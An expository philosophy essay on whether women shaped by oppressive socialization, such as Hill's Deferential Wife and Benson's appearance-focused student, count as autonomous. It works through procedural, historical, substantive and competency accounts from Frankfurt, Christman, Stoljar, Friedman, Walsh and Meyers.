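# Oppressive socialization and relational critiques of procedural autonomy

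## Autonomy, servility and the accounts in dispute

Personal autonomy is self-government, which means acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. Since the 1970s most philosophers have held that these are a person's own when she has reflected on them, or could, and stands by them. Feminist philosophers have asked whether this is enough for someone whose upbringing taught her to put herself last, since the same upbringing may have shaped the judgment she uses when she reflects. Much of the debate is about an invented character, the Deferential Wife, from the moral philosopher Thomas Hill's essay on servility.

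### The Deferential Wife and the student

Hill's essay came out in *Women's Liberation* (1973), an issue of The Monist, and Cambridge University Press reprinted it in 1991. The Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see and has sex whenever he is in the mood. She moves to a new city so that he can have a better job, and treats her own friendships and her preferences about where to live as insignificant. She seldom forms interests, values or ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. Hill specifies that she is not deferring in exchange for her husband's deference in other areas, or in order to be happy, though she is happy. She also loves her husband, but Hill holds that love alone does not explain her behavior.

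The Wife's beliefs matter as much as her actions. Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, quotes a part of Hill's description that many discussions leave out, in which the Wife answers the women's movement. She agrees that women are the mental and physical equals of men, if not their superiors, but thinks that a woman's proper role is to serve her family. She takes pride in doing this well and denies that anyone is trampling on her rights. Her low estimate of herself therefore shows in her decisions, where she gives her own wishes very little weight against her husband's, rather than in a false belief about what women can do.

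Hill's own subject was self-respect rather than autonomy. *Servility and self-respect* (Hill, 1991) starts from a puzzle about the submissive housewife. She seems morally defective, yet if she sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else seems to have a right to complain. Hill argues that a servile person fails to appreciate her equal basic rights as a human being, either because she is unaware of her standing as an equal or because she values it less than she should. He restates this view in *Self-respect reconsidered*, the next chapter of the 1991 book. The Wife may accept that women are as able as men without seeing that this gives her wishes an equal claim, or she may see it and not care much.

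One could accept all of that and still think she governs herself, since a person might value herself too little and still be fully in charge of her life. Autonomy theorists took up the case because many readers also feel that she isn't running her own life at all.

To isolate that reaction, Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* (2023) removes every outside pressure from the story. The Wife's husband does not threaten her, divorce would not ruin her, and she has decent alternatives. Garnett concedes that this is unrealistic, because many and probably most women who commit to unequal relationships are taking the best of a bad set of options. But a woman who grudgingly defers for material security is much like someone who hands her purse to a mugger, in that the problem is her circumstances. The Wife would gladly defer without such pressure, so if she is oppressed, the oppression lies in her own values.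 Philosophers call this internalized oppression, which means accepting norms that keep one's group subordinate, either as true or as one's own standards.

That explains why she seems willing. To explain why she also seems not to govern herself, Garnett looks at how she reasons. When she draws up a guest list, her reason for inviting certain people is that her husband wants them there, and she would have had an equally strong reason to invite others if he had wanted them instead. A robber's threat has the same effect. It gives the victim a reason to hand over her money or her ring, or to stand on one leg, depending only on what the robber demands. Nobody threatens the Wife, but her conduct follows another person's will in the same open-ended way.

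Garnett carefully distinguishes ordinary devotion from servility. Suppose a daughter moves her elderly father into her home because she judges that this would be best for him. She is acting on her own view of his interests, and would refuse him if she thought a care home would suit him better. A daughter who moves him in simply because he wants it is obeying him. She may also love him very much, which is one reason servility is hard to spot from outside.

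In 1991 the philosopher Paul Benson described an eighteen-year-old college student who does very well in her studies, has many friends and leads an active life. She also regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", and spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, her make-up and the shape of her body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* treats her case as a standard example alongside Hill's. She has plausibly absorbed the fashion industry's norm that a woman's appearance determines her worth. Some theorists would call her wish for these beauty treatments an adaptive preference, meaning one that has adjusted to restricted or unjust options.

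The student takes orders from nobody but applies a general standard to herself, in one part of a life that otherwise seems to go well. The Wife gives way to one man's wishes in nearly everything. Both cases probably stem from oppressive socialization, the upbringing and social pressure that teach members of a subordinated group norms that keep them subordinate. Both are also awkward for any theory of autonomy, because either woman might well say that she stood by what she was doing if someone asked her.

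### Reflection as the test

Kant used "autonomy" for the will's power to give itself the moral law. The dispute here is about personal autonomy, which can concern any part of a life, from a career to a haircut. Personal autonomy also differs from freedom. A prisoner, for example, may lack the freedom to act on desires that are entirely her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the usual requirements for personal autonomy into two families. Competency conditions include rational thought, self-control and the absence of systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions concern whether the desires a person acts on are really hers. Nothing in Hill's description makes the Wife obviously incompetent, so whether she is autonomous seems at first to depend on authenticity.

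Procedural accounts treat a preference as authentic, and so autonomous, if the person formed it, or would endorse it, through the right kind of reflection. These accounts are normally also content-neutral, which means that no preference counts as non-autonomous simply because of its object. The same test applies to a wish to enter a convent and a wish to join the army, and either could pass or fail.

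Some procedural accounts are structural, meaning that they define autonomy only by how a person's attitudes fit together at the time. Harry Frankfurt's, the best known, starts from the observation that people have desires about their desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him, so when he takes the drug he acts on a desire he disowns. On Frankfurt's view, a desire belongs to a person in the way autonomy requires when she wholeheartedly identifies with it, wanting it to move her and not being divided about this.

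The Deferential Wife easily passes the hierarchical test for autonomy. She wants to serve her husband, wants that desire to direct what she does, and is proud of serving him. Andrea Westlund, who argued this point in 2003, found her remarkable partly because she "seems so unambivalent about her subservient role".

Garnett argues that no prominent modern theory of the true self, Frankfurt's included, can systematically exclude deference. The Wife's deference might express settled ideas about the duties of a wife, or respond to her judgments about what she has reason to do. Theorists of the self mostly want to avoid positing a mysterious inner person, so they define the self by the role that certain attitudes play in someone's actual psychology. But human psychology is so plastic that attitudes with almost any content could come to play that role, which Garnett calls "the problem of the plastic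 self". Unless theorists imagine a self quite separate from the woman's real thoughts and feelings, they have to allow that her true self may itself be deferential.

Structural accounts also face objections. If a hypnotist gave a woman both a desire and a wholehearted endorsement of it, the woman would satisfy Frankfurt's condition, though few people would say that she governs herself. A second objection applies directly to the Wife. If her upbringing makes us doubt her desire to serve, it also gives us reason to doubt her approval of that desire. We could ask whether she approves of her approval, but the same doubt would arise again, and structural accounts give no reason to stop at any particular level.

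Historical accounts respond by making a preference's autonomy depend on how it was formed, or on how the person would judge that process. John Christman, for instance, asks whether she resisted the desire's development, or would have done so had she attended to it. This is a natural way to deal with the hypnotist, but it is less clear how far it helps with upbringing in general, since nobody chooses her first values. Killmister describes the difficulty in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*: autonomous action should come from the self, yet the self often appears to be the product of outside influences. Garnett adds that people may acquire deferential values through the same education and socialization that give them all their other basic values. A historical theorist therefore has to explain which influences undermine a preference's autonomy and which merely produce the preference.

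### Why many feminists wanted neutrality

Even so, some of the best-known defenders of content-neutral accounts are feminists. Their reasons come partly from an older feminist distrust of the whole idea of autonomy, which early writers associated with the self-made man who needs nobody and owes nobody anything. If autonomy required that sort of self-sufficiency, a woman who built her life around her children or a sick parent would fall short by definition. Content-neutral accounts drop this requirement, so a preference for marriage, for mutual dependence or for the religion one was born into can be as autonomous as a preference for living alone or breaking away.

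Neutrality also leaves room for differences between women. Race, class and culture affect what people want from their lives, and Diana Meyers, who defends a neutral account built on skills of self-discovery and self-direction, warns against a theory that would "homogenize" them. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that this severely limits their education and movement and leaves them dependent on the men of their community, but they also value the modesty it signifies and the standing it gives them above other Muslim women. They have weighed these things, even if one thinks they did so badly, and Narayan objects to descriptions of such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy".

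Neutral theorists also worry about paternalism, in which other people interfere with or override an adult's choices for her own good. Autonomy is widely thought to protect her against this. If only good choices could be autonomous, she would lose that protection exactly when somebody disagreed with her. Neutral theorists therefore distinguish ruling oneself from ruling oneself rightly. Narayan, who has the power of the state in mind, sets a very low standard, on which a choice is autonomous if it comes from a normal adult who has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and whom nobody literally coerced. The Wife meets that standard whether or not she has reflected on her choices. Most feminist theorists want a more demanding one, because Narayan's leaves out subtler effects that gender norms might have on a person's ability to choose.

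A further argument appeals to respect, but it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Marilyn Friedman argues that if neutral and non-neutral accounts are otherwise about equally convincing, we should prefer the neutral one, because a demanding theory will lead people to see more of their fellows as failed persons and to respect fewer of them. Daventry replies that disrespect can count against a theory only if we know whom it would be disrespectful to call non-autonomous before we know what autonomy is. Answering "the people who really are autonomous" begs the question. She adds that nobody accuses Frankfurt of disrespecting the unwilling addict, and that we call people immoral or unfree without supposing that our definitions must spare their feelings.

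This seems right about respect as evidence for what autonomy is. It weakens the rest of the case for neutrality much less, and Daventry allows that there may be other grounds for preferring neutrality. The arguments from care and from difference don't depend on anyone feeling insulted. The fear of interference is a less clear case, because it gives us a reason to be careful about how we act on a finding that someone lacks autonomy, which is not obviously a reason to think that she has it.

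### What the critics would add

Relational accounts of autonomy differ in the role they give social relations. On causal accounts, these relations build or damage the abilities that autonomy requires. For example, a girl whose family mocks every opinion she offers may never learn to work out what she thinks. On constitutive accounts, social conditions are part of autonomy itself. Marina Oshana holds, for instance, that an enslaved person lacks autonomy, however clear her mind and firm her will, because she does not have actual power over the direction of her life.

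Substantive accounts include values in the definition of autonomy. A weak substantive account requires value-laden attitudes or abilities but rules out no particular preference. On such an account, a woman with no self-respect might lack autonomy even in choosing a career that nobody would call subservient. On a strong substantive account, some preferences cannot be autonomous because of their content. A preference to be enslaved, for example, would not be autonomous however long the person had reflected on it. Natalie Stoljar reaches this kind of verdict on the Wife, who in Stoljar's view lacks autonomy because she acts on false norms that tie a woman's worth to pleasing men.

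Procedural accounts of autonomy can be relational too. They are typically relational in the causal sense, since their defenders accept that a bad upbringing can weaken reflection. But these defenders hold that it need not, and that a woman whose critical faculties survived intact could endorse oppressive norms with full autonomy. Westlund's theory is content-neutral but makes a relation to other people part of the definition of autonomy. "Relational" is therefore a poor synonym for "substantive", though writers sometimes use the two interchangeably.

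Local autonomy is autonomy in a particular choice or preference, and global autonomy is autonomy over one's life as a whole. An addicted smoker can direct her life well and still be unable to control her smoking. Benson's student may similarly lack autonomy only about her looks. If the Wife lacks autonomy, she lacks it in much more of her life, since she defers about her clothes, her friends, her sexual life and the city she lives in. Autonomy may also come in degrees. Friedman thinks that a preference for a subservient role can pass the threshold for autonomy if it reflects a woman's deepest commitments, but that she is then less autonomous than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

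### What could be missing

One serious view is that nothing is missing from the autonomy of a deferential person who endorses her deference. A procedural theorist can say that the Wife governs herself but, as Hill thought, respects herself too little, and that this complaint belongs elsewhere in ethics, not in a theory of autonomy. Anyone who finds that unsatisfying has to answer a dilemma that Garnett sets out. If self-government is government by the self, the Wife may well have it, because her deference may belong to her deepest self. If it is something else, such as the ability to recognize what is truly valuable, it is fair to ask why we should call it self-government. Recognizing what is valuable and governing oneself are both good, but someone has to show that they are the same good.

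Deference alone does not establish that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy either. *Deep Deference, Autonomy, and The Deferential Wife*, a dissertation from the University of California, Riverside, compares Hill's character with an anti-feminist who is just as committed to deferring to her husband in every area of their joint life but who, by stipulation, made that commitment autonomously. If such a woman is possible, two wives could defer to their husbands in the same ways while only one of them governed herself. Whatever the Deferential Wife lacks would then have to lie in how she came to her commitment, her ability to reflect on it, or how she regards herself in holding it.

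## How internalized norms can pass a historical test

Historical accounts of autonomy try to explain what the Deferential Wife lacks by how she came to her commitment. John Christman developed an influential account of this kind over some twenty years, with oppressive upbringings in mind from early on. In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, Christman (1991) describes a woman whose culture drilled into her that women should aspire only to be humble companions to their husbands. She moves to a society with plenty of opportunities for women but stays with a husband who abuses her and tells her she can leave whenever she likes. Only her own desires keep her there. Christman wants to explain why she is unfree by pointing to the oppressive process that gave her those desires, without ruling out any desire because of its content. It is doubtful that his theory can do this, and some of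 the reasons also apply to other procedural theories.

### What Christman requires

On the 1991 account, a person is autonomous relative to a desire if she meets four conditions:

1. She was in a position to reflect on the process by which she developed the desire.
2. She did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
3. Her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection, unless she autonomously chose to expose herself to them.
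4. Her judgments in this reflection, and the desires she ends up with, are minimally rational.

Resisting a desire's development means being moved to try to counteract it. The second condition can be hypothetical, so it covers people who have never thought about where their desires came from. The third condition excludes drugs, emotional stress and anything else known to cloud "a person's normal ability to reflect at all". It also answers the regress objection to structural accounts, because it requires only that these factors be absent, not that a person approve of her own approval.

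The rationality condition requires consistency. A person fails it if she acts on openly contradictory beliefs, or if she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She can meet it even if her beliefs are false or poorly supported. Christman does not require correct values, because he thinks we can tell whether someone is acting freely without first settling our moral disputes. He adds that a person who freely does wrong has something valuable that someone controlled by a hypnotist lacks, however bad the action is.

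The person judges the process and not its result. Her autonomy in love, for example, depends on her attitude to how she fell in love, not to whom she ended up loving. She also judges in retrospect. If a grown woman looks back on her parents' methods without objecting to them, Christman regards the traits those methods produced as autonomous, even if she had no say at the time.

The test does fairly well with changes that people undergo as adults. Christman discusses a slave who, like the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, gets rid of every desire that her chains would frustrate. If the chains forced this change on her, she could not have resisted it, though she presumably would have if she could, so she is no freer than before. By contrast, a Tibetan monk who has meditated in one room for years and never wants to leave it loses no freedom if somebody chains the door. The verdict on the slave seems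 right largely because she had other desires before the chains changed her, and we can imagine her objecting to the change because of them. A child who is still acquiring her first values has no earlier point of view from which to object.

Christman kept revising the account. In a companion paper of 1991, he stated it in three conditions and added that the reflection must involve no self-deception. The philosopher Alfred Mele noticed that its rationality requirement covered only the person's reflection on how a desire had developed. In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele (1993) reports that Christman wrote to him saying he wanted the requirement to cover the present as well. In a published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) called his earlier focus on desires narrow.

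The version of the test in Christman's 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*, applies to a person's "basic organizing values and commitments". Quante (2013), in *Autonomous by Default*, quotes its five conditions in full. Two concern competence. The person must be able to form effective intentions based on the value and must have a general capacity to reflect on it critically. The other three concern authenticity and are hypothetical. If she reflected critically on the value at length, in a variety of conditions and with an adequate description of its history, she must not be alienated from it, and no "reflection-distorting factors" may constrain this imagined reflection. A person is alienated from a value if she feels and judges that she cannot keep it as part of an acceptable story of her life.

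Michael Quante, a German philosopher, objects that "alienation" could mean anything from a lack of wholeheartedness to a violent rejection that tears a person apart. If mild alienation is enough to remove autonomy, Christman's new condition is about as demanding as Frankfurt's wholehearted identification, which Christman wanted to relax. Quante thinks it is more charitable to count only deep alienation. But then the condition excludes very few people, mainly those who cannot present a minimally settled sense of themselves to others.

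### The student looks back

Benson's example of a student who does well at nearly everything but regularly feels bad about her looks is a good test of both versions. Her family, her classmates and the fashion industry have taught her that a woman's worth depends on her appearance. By eighteen she uses this standard to judge how well she is doing, and no longer regards it as somebody's opinion.

Suppose she now reviews how she came to think this way. She remembers praise when she dressed up, an older cousin who taught her about make-up, and some teasing about her weight. To decide whether she objects to any of this, she needs some idea of what is good for her, and the norm is one of her firmest ideas about that. By that norm, the praise was encouragement, the cousin did her a favor, and the teasing was unkind but useful, so she finds nothing to resist.

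She also meets the other 1991 conditions. She can describe her history, she is sober and under no unusual stress, and her beliefs fit together. One of those beliefs is false, but the rationality condition does not require truth. Benson made this objection in 1991. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benson thinks the norms are so deeply ingrained in someone like the student that it is not plausible that she resisted the process, or would have resisted it even if she had been aware of it.

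Christman assumes that we can evaluate the influences that formed our preferences independently of the preferences themselves. We often can. Someone who learned to love jazz from a bullying teacher can criticize the bullying without relying on her love of jazz. It is much harder to evaluate the influences that formed a person's standard of her own worth, because she uses that standard to decide whether other people have treated her well.

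In the 2009 version, alienation is partly a matter of feeling, but the student's many negative feelings don't show that she wants to repudiate the norm. They are about her hair and her body, and she has them because she accepts the norm and thinks she falls short of it. If only deep alienation counts, she is far from being alienated from the norm.

Still, Benson's objection rests on a prediction about how someone would react, which won't hold for everyone. The student has other standards, and if she hates being manipulated, she may think differently about her beauty routine once she learns how advertisers profit from girls' anxieties. Christman's later version allows for such discoveries by requiring an adequate history and a variety of conditions. By contrast, Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, describes a woman who buys a crippling pair of stilettos although she understands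 the gender norms and economic forces behind her choice. She doesn't mind this history, and may even work in marketing the shoes. Walsh counts this case against Christman, though one could also say that a woman who knows all this and still wants the shoes has done everything self-government could require.

The test's implications for two women with the same upbringing are harder to defend. One still judges herself by her looks but resents the people who taught her to. The other accepts the lesson completely and is grateful for it. On Christman's account, only the grateful woman is autonomous with respect to the norm. He could add that the resentful woman may be more autonomous overall, since she sees what happened to her. But if this kind of upbringing threatens autonomy, it is strange that only the woman who did not fully accept its lesson counts as lacking autonomy with respect to the norm.

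Christman's own example raises the same difficulty. The woman who stays with her abusive husband will not listen to any argument for leaving, so she would presumably find nothing to resist in her upbringing. Christman says she is unfree because the methods used on her did not let her reflect on her emerging values "in light of reasonable alternatives". This may have been true when she was a girl, but such alternatives are all around her in her new country.

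Christman also says that his model is meant for adults whose childhoods were not manipulative and did not inhibit autonomy, and concedes that this is "a highly artificial assumption". On a strict reading, his 1991 conditions may not apply to her or to the student. He would then not have to call either woman autonomous, but he would need a separate account of what makes a childhood manipulative, which is what most of the dispute is about.

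### The women in Luker's study

In 2000, Natalie Stoljar argued more broadly that the procedural conditions theorists usually propose are all insufficient for autonomy. Her examples were real women from Kristin Luker's *Taking Chances*, a study of why women with free access to contraception had unwanted pregnancies and then elective abortions. Lee (2022) describes the study and Stoljar's interpretation of it in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*.

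Luker argued that the women had bargained with themselves over the benefits and drawbacks of contraception and had decided to risk pregnancy. She wanted to challenge the view that such women were simply irrational. Ignorance, lack of skill and lack of access did not explain the pregnancies.

Her interviews also revealed the norms behind this reasoning. Some concerned sex: women should not have active sex lives, it is unseemly for them to plan or initiate sex, and sex before marriage is wrong. Others concerned fertility: childbearing makes a woman worthier, a woman is worth marrying only if she can have children, and proving her fertility is a normal way to bargain for marriage. For a woman who believes these things, contraception has drawbacks that a doctor might easily overlook. If she keeps pills by the bed, for example, she has to admit to herself that she is planning to have sex.

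Luker's argument was about rationality, whereas Stoljar asks whether the women were autonomous. She thinks their decisions provoke what she calls the feminist intuition, that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous". She then considers five procedural conditions and argues that Luker's women would satisfy all of them. To see how, suppose a woman doesn't carry contraceptives because she thinks decent women don't plan for sex.

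Benson attacked the counterfactual condition. This woman might look back on what her mother and her church taught her and regard it as a good moral education, so she would not have resisted it. An endorsement condition requires her to approve of the desire that moves her, and she does, because she wants to be the sort of woman who leaves these things to chance. She also meets a self-knowledge condition if she knows why she takes the risk and can explain it to an interviewer. And she can think the matter over without inhibiting factors such as drink or panic.

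The remaining condition, internal coherence, is the least secure of the five. If one of Luker's women believes that sex before marriage is wrong but has it anyway, her attitudes conflict, and a coherence theorist might say she lacks autonomy for that reason. But she could remove the conflict by giving up either sex or the norm. A woman who consistently lived by the norm would have no such conflict, and Stoljar would presumably worry about her too. So incoherence may explain why some of Luker's women lacked autonomy, but it does not explain the feminist intuition, which is about the norm.

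Stoljar concludes that the problem lies in the content of the norms. A woman who accepts that motherhood makes her worthier accepts something false, and once she has internalized it, she cannot see the error. Stoljar therefore adds a requirement of normative competence, which includes the ability to recognize such errors.

Elizabeth Sperry objects that Stoljar misreads some of the interviews. A woman might want to prove her fertility because she believes that only mothers are real women. Or she might want to prove it because she knows that the men she could marry believe this, at a time when women had strong economic and social reasons to marry. In that case she is responding to other people's values and need not share them. Another interviewee gave up contraception because the burden of responsibility kept her from enjoying sex, which to Sperry looks more like a protest against these norms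 than submission to them. Sperry still accepts that a modest number of the women may have lacked autonomy. Stoljar's argument against procedural accounts requires only that some women internalized the norms, so Sperry's objection doesn't refute it. But her examples make it risky to infer internalized oppression from what someone chooses.

The argument also depends on the feminist intuition. A procedural theorist can agree that these norms are false and harmed the women who held them, yet deny that this shows a failure of self-government. Luker's account gives this reply some support, because it portrays women who weighed their situation and decided. If the five verdicts are right, we must reject either the intuition or the claim that such procedural conditions are enough for autonomy. Stoljar rejects the procedural claim, although the cases alone don't establish which of the two is wrong.

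### What counts as distorted reflection

Both versions of Christman's test require that nothing distort the person's reflection. If internalized norms distort it, the student and Luker's women fail the test after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conditions like this as a common response to the worry that an oppressed person's judgments about herself may be as tainted as her ordinary desires. Whether the response works depends on what "distort" means, and in particular on whether we can say that a norm distorts reflection without first judging the norm.

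Christman's examples of drugs and emotional stress suggest a purely psychological definition, on which a factor distorts reflection if it impairs a person's general ability to reflect. This definition is neutral about content, but it doesn't cover the student, who thinks well about most things and gets excellent grades.

One could say instead that an upbringing distorts reflection if it hides alternatives. This would cover a girl in a closed community who has never met a woman with a job. It does not obviously cover the student, who presumably knows people who don't care much about their looks. It also covers too much, because parents who teach a child not to be cruel seldom present cruelty as an option worth considering. Christman speaks of "reasonable" alternatives, which excludes cruelty, but only because we have already decided which ways of living are reasonable.

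A better definition would include how an upbringing affects a person's ability to question norms. Some families teach girls that even wondering whether wives should obey is wicked. A woman who feels guilty whenever she starts to question a norm cannot reflect on it properly, and we can say this without knowing whether the norm is true. The same is true of a man whose parents treated every doubt about their politics as a betrayal. This fits Christman's remark that a person isn't autonomous if her conditioning was so manipulative that she cannot reflect on it clearly, and it gives procedural theorists a good answer in a fair number of cases. But the student Benson describes doesn't doubt the norm, and nothing in the description suggests that guilt is stopping her.

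To cover her as well, we could say that her upbringing distorts her reflection by keeping her from seeing that her worth does not depend on her looks. This is probably true, but it assumes that the norm is false. A theorist who makes this claim is no longer neutral about content and is close to Stoljar's position.

The result of someone's reflection is not enough to show that the reflection was distorted. Quante mentions a case in which someone actually reflects and feels no deep alienation, but an observer thinks this reaction is inadequate and attributes it to disturbing factors. Unless the observer can identify these factors independently of her reaction, he is only complaining that she did not reach the conclusion he expected.

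### The wife who stays

On Marilyn Friedman's account, a person is autonomous when she acts on wants that she has reflectively endorsed and that express her deepest commitments. The reflection need not be conscious or especially intellectual, since a person can also attend to what she values through her emotions. Such reflection could in principle lead someone to choose subservience, a result that Friedman accepts but Benson and Stoljar reject.

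Friedman considers a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious or moral beliefs about marriage. If these beliefs are what she really cares about, her preference to stay can be autonomous, even if she realizes that staying will damage her autonomy in future. Autonomy is only one value among others, and Friedman thinks the woman may rank her future autonomy below keeping her marriage.

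Friedman cautions that under coercive conditions, someone's reflections are less likely to be a reliable guide to what she really cares about, though she may still be able to discern this and act on it. This caution does not depend on any view about whether marriage should be lifelong, since fear and exhaustion can make a woman of any religion say that she wants to stay when she doesn't. So we can seriously doubt whether this wife's choice is her own without doubting the value of her faith.

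This helps much less with the student. Nobody is threatening her, and her spending on hair and cosmetics probably reflects accurately what she cares about. Benson worries that she learned what to care about from an oppressive norm. Friedman can reply only that many people acquire their deepest commitments in this way, and that the student's may still be her own.

Friedman does concede something to her critics, since her threshold view counts the obedient wife as less autonomous than a woman who repudiates "autonomy-devaluing norms". Walsh points out that this view uses procedure to set the threshold but the substance of a choice to distinguish the higher levels. If two women reflect equally well on whether wives should obey but reach opposite conclusions, and one is more autonomous simply because of her conclusion, then Friedman's account is content-neutral at the threshold but not above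 it.

Perhaps there is a more neutral way to reach the same ranking. A woman who commits herself to obedience will probably make fewer decisions of her own afterwards, so she could have less autonomy over her life as a whole even if the commitment was entirely hers. This would explain why Friedman hesitates about the obedient wife, but it would poorly explain what is wrong with the student, because her beauty norm leaves her free to decide most things for herself.

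### Walsh's timeline

Mary Walsh, a political theorist, agrees with the critics that Christman's test relies too heavily on the person's own perspective, which may be a product of oppression. But she wants to keep the theory procedural and content-neutral. She proposes dropping the non-alienation condition and applying two other conditions to a choice at many points: when the person first makes it, while she maintains it, and as she carries it into the future.

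The first condition is competence, which means that the person can appraise her own life and that her choice isn't wholly traceable to some outside force. The second is dialogical reflection, an idea Walsh takes from Andrea Westlund. The person must be able to engage with perspectives other than her own, even if only in imagination. Someone who automatically dismisses every alternative, or who always justifies herself by citing her husband's opinions, does not meet this condition.

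Walsh's main example is a young woman who chooses to study nursing. At college she looks autonomous because she is fairly independent, considers other subjects, and feels comfortable with the influence her family and friends have had on her. But when she was growing up, relatives applauded her for helping with a sick sibling, her guidance counselor favored nursing, and most of the nurses she met were women. Walsh says these early pressures make her choice less autonomous. She may still choose nursing autonomously now, perhaps because she prefers close contact with patients, or she may drift into it and embrace it later.

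Walsh's approach handles mixed histories better than Christman's does. Walsh describes a woman who treasures her own arranged marriage but will not have one arranged for her daughter. She seems alienated from the way her marriage began but not from the marriage itself. A test that depends on a single attitude might be hard to apply to her, whereas Walsh can say that the woman had little autonomy when she married and has much more now.

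The historical test also covers the time after a choice is made. A nun who vows lifelong obedience can submit autonomously, but only for as long as she can still see that she might do otherwise, so her vow does not guarantee that her later obedience will be autonomous. Walsh applies the same reasoning to a deferential housewife, who may regard every alternative as corrupt or unnatural and still be autonomous if she can discern the alternatives and connect her choice to her own ends. Walsh therefore accepts the result that troubles Stoljar, that deference can be autonomous, but offers a more detailed way of finding out when it is not.

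The timeline may not be able to detect oppression, however. Suppose that another girl's parents are doctors, everyone praises her interest in medicine, and her counselor pushes her toward medical school. She is under as much pressure as the future nurse, and at ten she is probably no more competent or reflective. Walsh has a reason to pay special attention to the nurse, since she is particularly concerned with choices that leave some social groups worse off than others. But that reason comes from a judgment about gender and pay rather than from the timeline. We can use the timeline to identify when someone was in no position to question what she was learning, but we need a separate theory to judge whether the lesson was oppressive.

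Walsh also admits that oppressive socialization may taint a person's own assessment of all these moments, which is Benson's objection again. If the beauty student reviews her life at eighteen, thirty and fifty by the same standard of worth, she will probably give the same answer each time. Other people could do the reviewing, and Walsh does want societies to use her conditions to find and reduce the pressures that stunt reflection. But her threshold for autonomy is low, since a person only has to perceive her options and connect them to her own life, values or goals. The student can do that, so she counts as autonomous in the moment, though her childhood lowers the degree of her autonomy by an amount that nobody can state precisely.

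### Whether the argument proves too much

Everyone judges their upbringing partly by standards it gave them. Suppose a boy's parents teach him to keep his promises, and this becomes part of what he means by being a decent person. At thirty he looks back on his parents' methods, thinks they made him a decent person, and finds nothing to resist. He has reasoned just as the student did, but hardly anyone would say that he therefore lacks autonomy when he keeps his word.

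The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on autonomy in moral and political philosophy gives a good reason to resist the view that he lacks autonomy and that nobody is autonomous with respect to their first values. Basic autonomy, the minimal status of being responsible and able to speak for oneself, has to belong to most adults, because it bears on whether we hold them responsible, treat them as political equals and leave them free from unchecked paternalism. If people lost this status just by approving of their upbringing by inherited standards, almost nobody would have it.

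So if the student is non-autonomous, the circularity in her reasoning cannot be the reason. The falsity of her norm doesn't seem to explain it either, since people who inherit false beliefs about diet or the afterlife don't usually seem any less in charge of their lives. Her norm is bad for her, but so are many ambitions that we would regard as a person's own, such as a boxer's. Her norm does differ from these in helping to keep women subordinate, and that is probably the difference that matters most politically. But Stoljar still has to explain why a norm's role in subordinating women as a group should determine whether this particular woman governs herself.

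A more modest version of Benson's objection avoids the problem. On this version, the student's approval of her upbringing is only weak evidence that she governs herself, since she would probably approve of it whether or not it had damaged her autonomy. The same is true of the man who keeps his promises. Both pass Christman's test for the same reason, so the test can't show whether one is more autonomous than the other. One way to compare them is to ask whether each can recognize exceptions to the norm and act on them. The man can probably recognize a promise he ought to break, and break it. The student's approval of her upbringing doesn't show whether she can recognize an occasion when her looks don't matter, and stop worrying about them.

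## Damage to the skills and judgment that choice requires

An upbringing could damage a person's ability to recognize exceptions to a norm without changing whether she approves of the norm. Diana Tietjens Meyers therefore asks whether a person has the skills to work out what she wants and act on it. Susan Wolf, Natalie Stoljar and, in his early work, Paul Benson ask whether she can recognize good reasons for and against what she does.

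### Autonomy as a competency

Meyers started from a puzzle raised in a seminar on liberal feminism. If women want certain things because of their inferior position, satisfying those wants seems to give in to injustice, but ignoring them seems disrespectful to the women. *The Limits of 'Autonomy' for Feminist Theory* (Charles 2006) examines the theory that Meyers built in response, mainly in a 1989 book. Meyers thought that other theorists were looking for a part of the self untouched by upbringing. She doubted that there was one, and objected that a person could only discover such a self, not help to make it.

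She instead treats autonomy as a competency, like cooking. A cook combines many skills and may be barely adequate or superb. An autonomous person combines skills of self-discovery (finding out what she feels and wants), self-definition (deciding what sort of person to be) and self-direction (acting accordingly). A person's authentic self is the changing set of traits that emerges as she uses these skills. For example, a man who takes a job at a daycare center will have to become more patient and more sensitive to children's feelings, or find other work. Either way, his decisions help form his authentic self.

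Meyers lists the skills in her chapter in Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014). People use introspection to interpret their feelings, communication to get other people's advice, and memory to recall relevant experiences, including ones they have only read about. They use imagination to preview lives they might lead, and reasoning to compare them. Self-nurturing skills help them recover from failures without losing their self-worth. Volitional skills help them resist pressure to follow convention and keep to their goals.

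This gives the theory an advantage over Christman's historical test, because we can look for a missing skill without asking whether someone approves of her upbringing. If a woman is asked to describe a life quite unlike hers that might have suited her and cannot think of one, that is some evidence that her imagination is weak in this area, however good her actual life may be.

### What girls and boys learn

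Meyers thinks socialization develops these skills unevenly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her view, Western girls learn to be emotionally receptive and perceptive, which tends to strengthen self-discovery but hinder self-definition and self-direction. For example, a woman might know that she wants to go back to university but drop the idea when her family laughs at it. The opposite is likely for Western boys, and a man might pursue a career with determination without ever noticing that he hates it.

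Meyers nevertheless concludes that feminine socialization does more damage overall. Charles reports four reasons: girls learn to identify with fewer kinds of life, get less practice at making their own decisions, develop less independence of mind, and become more self-effacing and less assertive. For the last two, Meyers relied on pre-1989 research that found women less confident than men and more easily influenced.

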